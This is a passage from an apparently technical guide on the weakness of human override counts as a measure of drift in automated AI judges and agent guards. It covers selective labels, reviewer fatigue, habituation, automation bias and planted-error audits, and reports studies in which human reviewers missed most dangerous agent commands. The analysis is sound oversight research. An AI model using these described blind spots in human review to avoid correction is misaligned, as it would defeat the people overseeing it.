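Suppose the judge in the running example still gets 2% of its 10,000 weekly verdicts wrong, but the errors include 1% of the 9,500 routine verdicts and 21% of the 500 borderline ones. People still inspect 200 verdicts a week, but now they inspect 30.5% of the borderline ones and only 0.5% of the routine ones. They notice half of the errors they inspect, as before, and never override a right verdict. Now suppose the error rate on routine verdicts triples to 3%.

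| Per week, on average | Routine | Borderline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Verdicts inspected | 47.5 | 152.5 | 200 |
| Wrong verdicts before | 95 | 105 | 200 |
| Overrides before | 0.24 | 16.01 | 16.25 |
| Wrong verdicts after | 285 | 105 | 390 |
| Overrides after | 0.71 | 16.01 | 16.72 |

The overall error rate has almost doubled, from 2% to 3.9%, but overrides have risen only from about 16.3 to 16.7 a week. Chance alone makes the weekly count vary by about four in either direction. Even a sequential bet designed for exactly this change would take roughly eight years to reach the alarm threshold of 20 dollars.

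The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. When the team picked its 200 verdicts at random, people overrode two a week. When it starts to favour borderline cases, the expected number rises to 16, although neither the judge nor the amount of reviewing has changed. The paper CUSUM from the previous section would almost certainly raise an alarm in the first week. If the team later sends reviewers only borderline cases, overrides will rise again, to 21 a week. If an update makes the judge confident about half of its borderline cases without changing any verdicts, and people therefore treat those cases as routine, overrides will fall to about eight.

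Charting the two groups separately fixes much of the problem. Among routine cases alone, the share of inspected verdicts that people override rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and a betting test can detect that change in about ten to thirteen weeks. But the test needs a baseline override rate, and people override a routine verdict only about once every four weeks, so collecting even 20 overrides takes more than a year and a half.

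### Selective labels and verification bias

Machine learning researchers call this difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it using the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if a bail judge releases that defendant. The known outcomes therefore come from defendants whom a bail judge considered safe enough to release, and they are a poor guide to everyone else.

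Their solution, called contraction, uses the fact that some bail judges are more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient bail judge, because their outcomes are known. The algorithm under test then "detains" those it rates riskiest until its release rate matches that of a stricter bail judge. The researcher compares how many of the defendants the algorithm would release failed to appear with how many of those the stricter bail judge released did. The comparison is fair if both bail judges received similar cases, and it works even if they relied on facts missing from the data.

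Contraction would help less with overrides. A lenient bail judge may release most defendants, so most outcomes are known. Even the most thorough reviewer of an automated judge might open only 5% of its verdicts, which would leave very few reviewed cases for contraction to use.

Medical statisticians had met the problem much earlier, as verification bias. Doctors usually reserve a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose screening result looks bad, so they learn little about disease among patients who screened clear. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 invented patients who have a scan for cancer:

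| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan picked up 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those who had no biopsy as in those who did. That gives 67 cancers after an abnormal scan and 50 after a normal one, which lowers the sensitivity to 57%. The share of healthy patients with a normal scan rises from 58% to 91%. Similarly, if people mostly check the replies that an automated judge flags as bad, the judge will seem to miss far fewer bad replies than it really does.

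As de Groot and colleagues explain, the correction works only if the scan result alone decides who has a biopsy. If doctors also send some patients with normal scans for a biopsy because of a worrying symptom, those patients are more likely to have cancer than others with normal scans. Analysts can't tell from the data whether this has happened, because the symptom isn't recorded.

### Selection by chance, by the record and by what only the reviewer sees

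Whether a team can repair selection bias depends on why people inspected some cases and not others. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) tested several reasons by simulation in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*. They generated 10,000 cases, each with two recorded features and a yes-or-no outcome, and used a model that output the exact probability of each outcome. They then hid some outcomes in five ways and measured the model's performance on the rest. The table gives the AUC, the measure of ranking used earlier for faulty alert rules, and the precision, which is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right.

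| Outcomes that remain visible | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All (the true performance) | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Mostly cases the model finds hard | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mostly cases the model finds easy | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| All negatives, half of the positives | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| All positives, half of the negatives | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Inspecting cases at random only shrinks the sample, but choosing them by difficulty badly distorts the measured AUC. Someone who switched from inspecting easy cases to hard ones would see it fall from 0.91 to 0.68 even though the model had not changed. Difficulty here depends only on recorded features, so anyone who knows how those features affected the chance of inspection can correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that were rarely inspected. In the simulation, this restored the true figures.

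Weighting also worked in the last two rows, where selection depended on the outcome itself. Corbin and colleagues had written the selection rule, so they knew each case's chance of staying visible. In practice, a team would need to know the missing outcome to work out that chance.

Reviewers often know something that the data don't contain, such as that a customer called to complain. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how much this can hurt a model's predictions. They trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms which patients would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. The training labels came only from patients whom doctors had selected for an invasive test. Among tested patients, the models' AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770. For untested patients, the researchers checked the predictions against major heart problems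 in the next 30 days, and the AUC was worse than guessing, at between 0.381 and 0.478.

A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually has the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore go with a fairly high risk, and a model given only the ECG wrongly learns this association. Part of the drop may come from the change of outcome, because heart problems within 30 days are an imperfect sign of a blocked artery. But this change alone would more likely move the AUC towards 0.5 than below it, and a simulation without the change reproduced the failure.

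The same thing can happen with overrides. If reviewers open routine-looking verdicts mainly after a complaint, the ones they open will be wrong more often than the rest. If they are five times as likely to open a routine verdict when it is wrong, an estimate that treats the opened verdicts as typical will put the number of routine errors nearly five times too high. A constant exaggeration would cancel out in a comparison over time, as a constant catch rate does, but the flow of complaints is unlikely to stay constant.

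A team that makes no assumption about why people inspected some cases and not others can only place the judge's error rate within a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values, instead of a single one, for situations where decision-makers see more than the record. For the judge here, the range would be too wide to be useful. Even if reviewers caught every error in their 200 cases, they would find about 33, and the other 9,800 verdicts could all be right or all be wrong. The overall error rate could therefore be anything from 0.3% to 98.3%.

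### Alerts that remove their own evidence

Corbin and colleagues also studied models that affect which labels exist. Using records from Stanford's hospitals, they trained three models to predict whether a blood test would come back abnormal, one each for hematocrit, troponin I and sodium. When a model predicted a result with high confidence, an alert would advise the doctor not to order the test. If the doctor then skipped the test, there would be no result to check the prediction against.

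The researchers simulated this on 10,000 tests from 2020 for each model by deleting the results that an alert would have prevented. The deleted results were the easiest for the models to predict, so the remaining cases were harder than average. The apparent AUC fell by up to 20% although the models hadn't changed, so a hospital that followed the alerts might have scrapped a useful tool.

They correct for this by withholding a small random share of the alerts. If the software suppresses 5% of them, those tests go ahead as usual, and each result counts for 20 because it also represents 19 others that nobody will see. On average, the resulting estimates matched the true AUC at every setting they tried, but varied more as the withheld share shrank.

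The repair doesn't use overrides. Some doctors would ignore an alert and order the test anyway, but Corbin and colleagues treat those results as missing. A doctor's reasons for ignoring an alert probably depend on facts about the patient that aren't in the record, so nobody knows how much weight each result should have. Corbin and colleagues used only the cases where the alert was withheld, because those were chosen at random. They only simulated the deployment, however, and real doctors might behave differently once they know that alerts are sometimes withheld.

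A comparable fix for a judge that approves or blocks an agent's actions would be to ask the user about a small random share of the actions it allows. This would add little danger, unlike letting through blocked actions at random, and it would provide evidence about wrongly allowed actions, which users seldom notice on their own.

### Counting one override as 200

Corbin and colleagues' repair uses inverse-probability weighting, which a team can also apply to overrides. Each override counts as one divided by the probability $\pi_i$ that a person would inspect that case:

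$$\hat{T} = \sum_{\text{overrides } i} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

The total estimates how many verdicts people would have overridden if they had inspected every one. A routine override counts for $1/0.005 = 200$ and a borderline one for $1/0.305 \approx 3.3$. Before the judge gets worse, the expected weekly total is

$$0.2375 \times 200 + 16.01 \times 3.28 \approx 47.5 + 52.5 = 100,$$

which is half of the 200 errors, because people notice half of those they inspect. After the routine error rate triples, the expected total is $142.5 + 52.5 = 195$, again half of the true number. Weighting has turned a 3% rise in overrides into the correct 95% rise in errors.

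However, the estimate is very noisy. In 79% of weeks before the change, nobody overrides a routine verdict and the total is around 53. A single routine override adds 200. The standard deviation is 98, about as large as the estimate. Picking all 200 verdicts at random would give a standard deviation of 71, so favouring borderline cases has made the overall error rate harder to measure, even though reviewers now correct eight times as many errors. Weighting adds no information about routine cases, and a reliable alarm would still take ten weeks or more.

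Medical corrections are noisy in the same way. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the estimated sensitivity is 77% if two of the patients with a normal scan turn out to have cancer, and 87% if only one does. They also took a simulated dataset of 5,000 people, verified about 10% of them in five random draws, and obtained corrected AUCs between 0.550 and 0.852, compared with a true value of 0.750. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) reports that an earlier correction based on these weights had little bias but larger standard errors than the alternatives.

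Some methods limit the noise by capping the weights. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) caps each label's weight at four times that of a label drawn evenly from all the cases. An evenly drawn override here would count for 50, so routine overrides, which count for 200, would just reach that limit. A tighter cap would hide the drift. With a cap of 20, the standard deviation would fall to 16, but the weighted total would rise by only 17% when errors nearly double.

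Weighting also assumes that reviewers check every case equally carefully. They may well study a case the software has marked as borderline and only glance at a routine one. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of suspected elbow fractures in which patients who failed a simple test had an X-ray and most of the others received a phone call. Treating the two checks as equivalent made the test look better at ruling out fractures than it was. In the running example, if reviewers caught 70% of borderline errors and 20% of routine ones, the weighted total would rise by 41% instead of 95%.

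All of this depends on knowing the inspection probabilities. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) advises managers to record each case's audit probability with the case. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proves that when these probabilities are known and non-zero, a weighted estimate of average performance is unbiased even if both the judge and the statistical model that predicts the missing labels are wrong. The proof requires a label for every sampled case, which overrides don't supply, so a weighted total of overrides still estimates only what reviewers would catch.

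### Cases nobody inspects

If people never opened routine verdicts, the weight would be one divided by zero. Overrides would stay at 16.0 a week after the change, and no formula could recover the missing errors. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that such gaps are common when people decide which outcomes become known. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no outcomes for them.

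One proposed method fills the gap with the human decision. Where experts almost always make the same choice, it assumes they are right. That may be reasonable for child-welfare workers who have read a report and closed it. For an automated judge, it would mean assuming that every verdict nobody opens is correct, which is what the team wants to check.

The practical remedy is to keep the inspection rate above zero for every kind of case, which a team can do while still focusing on difficult ones. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper about using language models to label records such as job postings, has a person read every record that the model flags or finds ambiguous, plus a random sample of the rest. The share of labels that the person overturns in the random sample then corrects the estimate for the records nobody read.

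### Appeals against content moderation

Content moderation has by far the largest published counts of reversed decisions, because the EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them. These figures include decisions made by people as well as by software. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that compiles the platforms' official reports, reports a reversal rate of 39.1% for 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, with rates ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

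The post calls the reversal rate the closest thing available to a "self-graded error rate". It is not close. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the complaints it decided in that half-year. But its own report, as Global Dating Insights summarises it, puts the accuracy of its automated decisions at 97.6%, based on later checks. Both figures can be right if people appeal wrong decisions much more often than right ones. Let $e$ be the share of all decisions that are wrong, $R$ the share of appeals that succeed, and $k$ the number of times likelier people are to appeal a wrong decision than a right one. If the people who handle appeals make no mistakes, then

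$$\frac{R}{1-R} = k \times \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

With $e = 2.4\%$ and $R = 46.2\%$, $k$ is about 35. This is only an illustration, because TikTok's complaints also concern decisions that its automated systems didn't make. If the error rate doubled and people's behaviour stayed the same, the reversal rate would rise to 64%. If people instead became twice as likely to appeal right decisions, it would fall to 30%. If both happened, it would be 47%, almost unchanged even though the error rate had doubled.

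A low reversal rate can mean that a platform makes few mistakes or that it receives many weak appeals. YouTube, which has the lowest rate of the large services, also issued 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. The rate also depends on how appeals are counted. According to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, Tumblr approved 42% of user appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates.

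A change in procedure could easily be mistaken for drift, as the figures from out-of-court bodies show. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. In the second half, 85.5% of their decisions went against the platform, according to the blog post. Much of that rise probably came from platforms failing to supply the disputed content, rather than from worse moderation. Appeals Centre Europe rules for the user by default when this happens, and 72% of its decisions in the year to March 2026 were such defaults. Most of them concerned account suspensions, which it began to accept in June 2025. Where it could review the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions.

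The number of successful challenges can also grow much faster than the error rate. In the year to March 2026, the centre reviewed 45 disputes about suspected scams that platforms had left online and overturned 80% of the decisions. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports the centre's figures for the year to September, which overlaps the earlier period by six months. The number of such cases grew more than twentyfold, while the share in which the centre found a violation rose by only six percentage points. Platforms may have left more scams online, but people may also have become more willing to report them, and neither figure is enough to separate these explanations.

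Almost nobody checks decisions that users don't challenge. Drecksler (2026) reports in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and that automated systems removed 94.1% of them without human review. Reviewing a random sample of those removals would give a better estimate of the software's error rate than any number of appeals.

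On 30 November 2026, the European Commission gave Meta four months to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) says that users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Reports will probably rise in spring 2027 even if Meta's moderation doesn't change.

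## Why people stop overriding

Most of the calculations so far assume that reviewers catch a steady 50% of the errors they inspect, but in practice the rate varies. Reviewers tire within a session, and over months they can get used to letting errors pass. They tend to go along with a verdict they have already seen, and they overlook rare errors. They may also check less because the judge has improved, which is sensible until the judge gets worse again.

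A low but steady catch rate only slows a drift detector down, whereas a falling one makes the judge look better than it is.

### The easiest action

Tired people tend to do whatever takes the least effort. Hospital staff can dismiss an alert with a click, so fatigue raises the override rate and would make a sound alert rule look faulty. An automated judge's verdict stands unless someone overrides it, so fatigue lowers the override rate and would make a faulty judge look sound.

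People can override an alert with little thought. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4.4 million medication alerts at two Riyadh hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017. Staff overrode 95.2% of them. The software asked for a reason each time, but for 38% of overrides staff chose the menu entry for giving no reason, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which explains nothing. They typed a reason only 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Only about one override in a thousand had a readable comment, so a team that wanted to find faulty rules from the wording of comments, as the Boston hospital group did, would have had little to read.

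A high share of appropriate overrides is not evidence that people are paying attention. Two pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overrides and judged 79% appropriate. But most of the hospitals' alerts warned about duplicate drugs, and the software could raise several of these when a doctor merely combined tablets of different strengths to make up one dose. Someone who dismisses every alert unread will be right whenever the alert was unnecessary. The danger is with rarer alerts, such as those for new drug allergies, where the pharmacists approved of only 16 of 37 overrides.

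High override rates don't prove fatigue either, although *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital software, includes them in its definition of alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using 1.6 million reminders and drug alerts shown to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. For each extra reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. This suggests that the number and repetition of reminders matter more than how hard clinicians work, though the study compared clinicians with one another,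 and those who receive many reminders may differ in other ways.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured a catch rate directly in the August 2026 study that supplied the 13.6% figure used earlier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment where Claude Code asked permission for its actions. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

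The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Early in a session the testers blocked about 17%, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. The classifier's rate did not depend on session length.

For overrides, the overlap between what people and the classifier caught matters more than either total. People blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. They therefore did worse on the commands where the judge needed correcting, presumably because the danger in those commands was less obvious. With only six blocks, the 95% confidence interval for the 5% runs from about 2% to 11%. Still, the estimate is below roughly 6%, the catch rate at which the random audit in the running example becomes faster than overrides at detecting drift.

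The study has serious limits as evidence about overrides. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. They were also approving an agent's actions rather than correcting a judge's verdicts. Someone checking a judge's grades may be more attentive than a programmer trying to dismiss a prompt. The study makes a fall in the catch rate during long sessions plausible, but the size of the fall may not carry over to other work.

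### Experts who kept finding cancers

Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the 1940s, when Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and did worse after half an hour. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looks for the same decline in 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in the English screening programme. The share of cancers the experts found did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which take most of them more than two hours.

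However, the share of women the experts recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th case. The reduction came from fewer false alarms. The experts also sped up, from 74 seconds per case to 55. In terms of the override formula, the catch rate held steady while the false-override rate fell. If each recall were an override, the number of overrides would have dropped by 30% with no change in the errors caught.

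Other real-world studies have found mixed results. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite one in which airport baggage screeners worked either for 20 minutes or for up to an hour with optional breaks, and both groups detected the same share of simulated threats. A Norwegian study of mammograms found a small decline, with about 5% fewer cancers detected by the hundredth case than among the first ten. That study could not rule out that radiologists had put difficult cases aside for later.

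These results conflict with Anthropic's, but the work was very different. The breast-screening experts set their own pace and breaks, and a mistake could be fatal. Every prompt interrupted the coding testers' other work. A supervisor who checks a few support grades between meetings is probably more like the testers. A trained reviewer with time set aside for checking may stay much more attentive.

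### Errors too rare to expect

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that it affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. Earlier researchers tried making people wait before they answered, filming them, and using an eye tracker to point out the parts of the image they had not looked at, but none of these methods eliminated the effect. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, people looked for a letter T among distorted Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In the running example only 2% of the verdicts are wrong, so the effect could be stronger there.

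Unlike tiredness, this effect depends on how often the judge makes errors. If the judge gets worse, reviewers meet more errors and may start to expect them. Suppose the error rate doubles and the catch rate rises from 50% to 60%. Overrides then rise from 2 to 4.8 a week instead of 4, which makes the change easier to detect but exaggerates its size. If the judge improves, reviewers meet fewer errors and may stop expecting them. After a year with hardly any errors, they are likely to be at their least watchful when the next decline begins.

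### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

Habituation over months is a bigger problem for a drift detector than tiredness within a session, because it produces a trend. The most relevant evidence comes from open-source software, where people review pull requests (proposed changes to the code) written by AI agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

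The reviews were divided into ten equal groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. From the least experienced group to the most experienced, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Prolific reviewers may be over-represented in the most experienced group, so it is safer to compare each person's earlier and later reviews. That comparison shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often in their later reviews, and 28% approved less often.

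Yu and colleagues checked whether reviewers had become more lenient about everything by comparing AI-written pull requests with human-written ones in the same projects. General leniency would have raised approval of both, but only approval of AI-written requests rose. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human-written requests and 30.7% of the AI-written ones. By June, they approved 29.1% of the human-written requests, and the rate for AI-written ones was ten points higher than that.

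But better AI code would produce the same divergence. The study's four main coding agents all received updates in 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They regard the decline in comments as a sign of habituation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents should still inspect the code just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code, because a careful reviewer has less to say about good code.

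Two other checks favour habituation but are not conclusive. People who reviewed code from several agents became more approving of three of them by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which would be a coincidence if only one agent had improved. Approval also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. But the two are difficult to separate, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes and half of the reviewers had no more than 17 reviews.

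If the code did not improve at all, these reviewers' requests for changes halved because the reviewers themselves changed. In a team that reviews an automated judge, a similar fall in overrides would hide a doubling of the judge's error rate. If the code improved enough to explain the whole trend, the reviewers behaved correctly. A team can't tell which of these happened from the approval record alone.

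Evidence from hospitals about habituation is conflicting. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over the following months. They cite another study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The doctors in Seoul, described earlier, overrode more alerts after about a year. Habituation is therefore a risk that a team would need to measure, because a standard monthly correction for it would be guesswork.

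As people gain experience, they may also switch from approving each of an agent's actions to watching it and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A log of rejected prompts would reflect the decline in step-by-step approval but not the increase in interruptions.

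### When the verdict is already on the screen

Automation bias, which was slight among the Allegheny call workers, can affect even a reviewer's first case. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of dark and light cells. People working alone misclassified one easy type of sample 4% of the time, but this rose to about a third of the time when a simulated AI recommended the wrong answer. Telling them that the AI could make mistakes barely helped while they could see its advice.

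One reason is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's answer before or after making their own judgment. Its 150 participants read witness statements and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last of three cases, a fictitious AI contradicted the statements. Of the people who gave their own judgment first, 66.2% got this case right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's answer first.

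The advantage mostly disappeared at the next step. When the first group saw the AI's answer and had to confirm or change it, 43.2% gave the right final answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same kind of step, and that difference could be chance. Few people accepted the wrong answer, but many switched to "medium", which the researchers also counted as wrong. Judging first also has a drawback, because the AI's advice helped when it was right.

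Anchoring also biases the labels a team might use to evaluate its judge. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. They scored the model against the workers' majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of correct labels the model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the model's suggestions.

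The task was subjective, and some suggestions may have included themes that people working alone had missed. Part of the rise could be real improvement in the labels, but a team that collects corrections this way can't tell how much.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call uncritical acceptance of a model's labels the "rubber-stamp effect". The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* adds that many teams feed human corrections back into the judge as examples. If reviewers anchored on the judge's original answers, the corrected judge keeps its original bias, which now appears to have human approval. It will also agree with those reviewers more often, so overrides will fall even if its verdicts have not improved.

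People do not always defer, however. In an experiment in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants were free to accept a pre-filled recommendation, but they adjusted it 63% of the time, and accuracy fell. Reviewers like these would produce plenty of overrides, and many would be false.

Reviewers' deference to the judge distorts a comparison over time only if it changes, but changing the judge can also change what reviewers see. A new model might explain its verdicts more fluently, whether or not they are right, and reviewers might then challenge fewer of them. The catch rate would fall when the judge changes, which is when the team most needs it to stay the same.

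### A 3.4-fold rise that leaves no trace

Suppose the reviewers in the running example start out like Anthropic's testers early in a session, and catch 17% of the errors they inspect. They then make

$$200 \times 0.02 \times 0.17 = 0.68$$

overrides a week. If their catch rate falls to 5% while the judge's error rate rises from 2% to 6.8%, they make

$$200 \times 0.068 \times 0.05 = 0.68.$$

The judge now issues 680 wrong verdicts a week instead of 200, a 3.4-fold rise, and the expected number of overrides hasn't moved.

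Tiredness within a session has this effect only if the sessions change. Assume, as a simplification, that reviewers catch 17% of errors among the first 50 verdicts of a session and 5% after that. If they inspect 40 verdicts a day, their catch rate is always 17%. If they get busy and do all 200 on Friday afternoon, it drops to

$$\frac{50 \times 0.17 + 150 \times 0.05}{200} = 8\%.$$

A change in the schedule has more than halved the overrides. This is easy to correct for, because software can record each verdict's position in the session, and the team can then compare overrides from only the early part of each session. This won't help against habituation, which affects the first verdict of the day as much as the last.

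*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores the possibility that asking people to review more can make a system less safe. The paper simulates a guard that decides which of 125 agent actions to send to a human reviewer. If the reviewer can handle 25 actions before tiring, sending every action lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best policy sends 64% of the actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through.

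The simulation used no real reviewers. Turan assumes that a reviewer is perfect up to a fixed capacity, then gets two percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a floor of 20%. The paper acknowledges that its result follows from this assumption. Anthropic's testers caught 17% even when fresh, which is below the simulated reviewer's floor. The mechanism also applies only to a guard that gives the riskiest actions priority but does not send them earliest, so harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. In a random sample of verdicts, extra reviews late in a session would catch few errors but would not undo the earlier catches.

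### Planting known errors

A team can measure the catch rate by planting wrong verdicts on cases with a known right answer and counting how many the reviewers override. The team leaves these overrides out of the drift statistics, and the software must prevent planted verdicts from taking effect. The team can measure false overrides in the same way, using verdicts known to be right.

The number needed depends on the fall the team wants to detect. For a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 25%, with the usual 5% level and 80% power, a common approximation gives

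$$n = \frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{(0.50-0.25)^2} \approx 55$$

planted errors in each period. The slightly more careful formula used earlier for the audit gives 58. A fall from 17% to 5% takes about 103 in each period. A fall from 50% to 40%, which roughly doubles the time to detect drift, takes about 385.

Fifty-five planted errors per period are enough to show that reviewers have become worse at catching errors, but they allow only a rough correction to the estimate of the judge's error rate. Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 55 planted errors in the first period and 14 of 55 in the second, while overrides per inspected verdict stay the same. The best estimate is that the judge's error rate has doubled, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.4 times the old rate. Allowing for chance variation in the overrides would widen that interval.

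Airports have long used this method. Their software projects images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real bags, and regulators in many countries require it. Screeners learn immediately when they have found a fake, and in the United States those whose monthly score falls below a standard must retrain. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A reviewer who learns to recognise the fakes can score well while missing real ones.

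Planting realistic errors is particularly hard with an automated judge. A good judge seldom gets clear cases wrong, so flipping its verdict on a clear case is easy but unrealistic. Anthropic's testers were about three times as likely to block a command that the classifier also blocked as one it missed, so errors planted in easy cases could badly overstate how often reviewers catch errors. Reusing errors that reviewers have overridden has the same flaw, since somebody already noticed those. Mistakes found by random audits would be best, but the audit in the running example finds about one a month. A team could show each one to several reviewers, but building up a varied stock would still take a long time.

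Planting errors also changes what it measures. If 55 planted errors a month, or about 13 a week, replace some of the 200 verdicts that reviewers inspect each week, the share of wrong verdicts reviewers see rises from 2% to about 8%. When Becker and colleagues scattered 50 extra targets among 250 ordinary displays, people found more of the real targets. The benefit came from making targets seem more common, rather than from the feedback people received.

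But when people searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they had learned to look for that letter's features, not to search more thoroughly. If a team plants only misapplied refund rules, its reviewers may get better at spotting those but no better at spotting a new kind of mistake introduced by an update. The team would then see a high catch rate for planted errors just as the catch rate for real errors fell. Teams should vary the errors they plant and start well before the comparison begins, because starting halfway through it could itself raise the number of overrides.

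*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss planted errors. It also warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. The paper proposes watching review times as well, but these are no substitute for measuring how many errors people catch. The mammogram experts sped up by a quarter without missing more cancers. In the code study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue.

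### Judging first, rotation and fewer requests

Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that a team can prevent anchoring by asking for the reviewer's own label before showing the judge's verdict. The software also needs to store that first label, because most of the benefit is lost if it keeps only the final decision. The team can then count a disagreement whenever the first label differs from the verdict, even if the reviewer later accepts the verdict.

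This takes much more work than glancing at a verdict. According to the University of New Hampshire's page, people find it hard to score a long answer against a complicated rubric without help, and their scores vary. If reviewers label every inspected case this way, inspecting takes nearly as much work as auditing. A team could do it for a small random share of the cases and compare those labels with the rest to see how strongly the verdict sways its reviewers.

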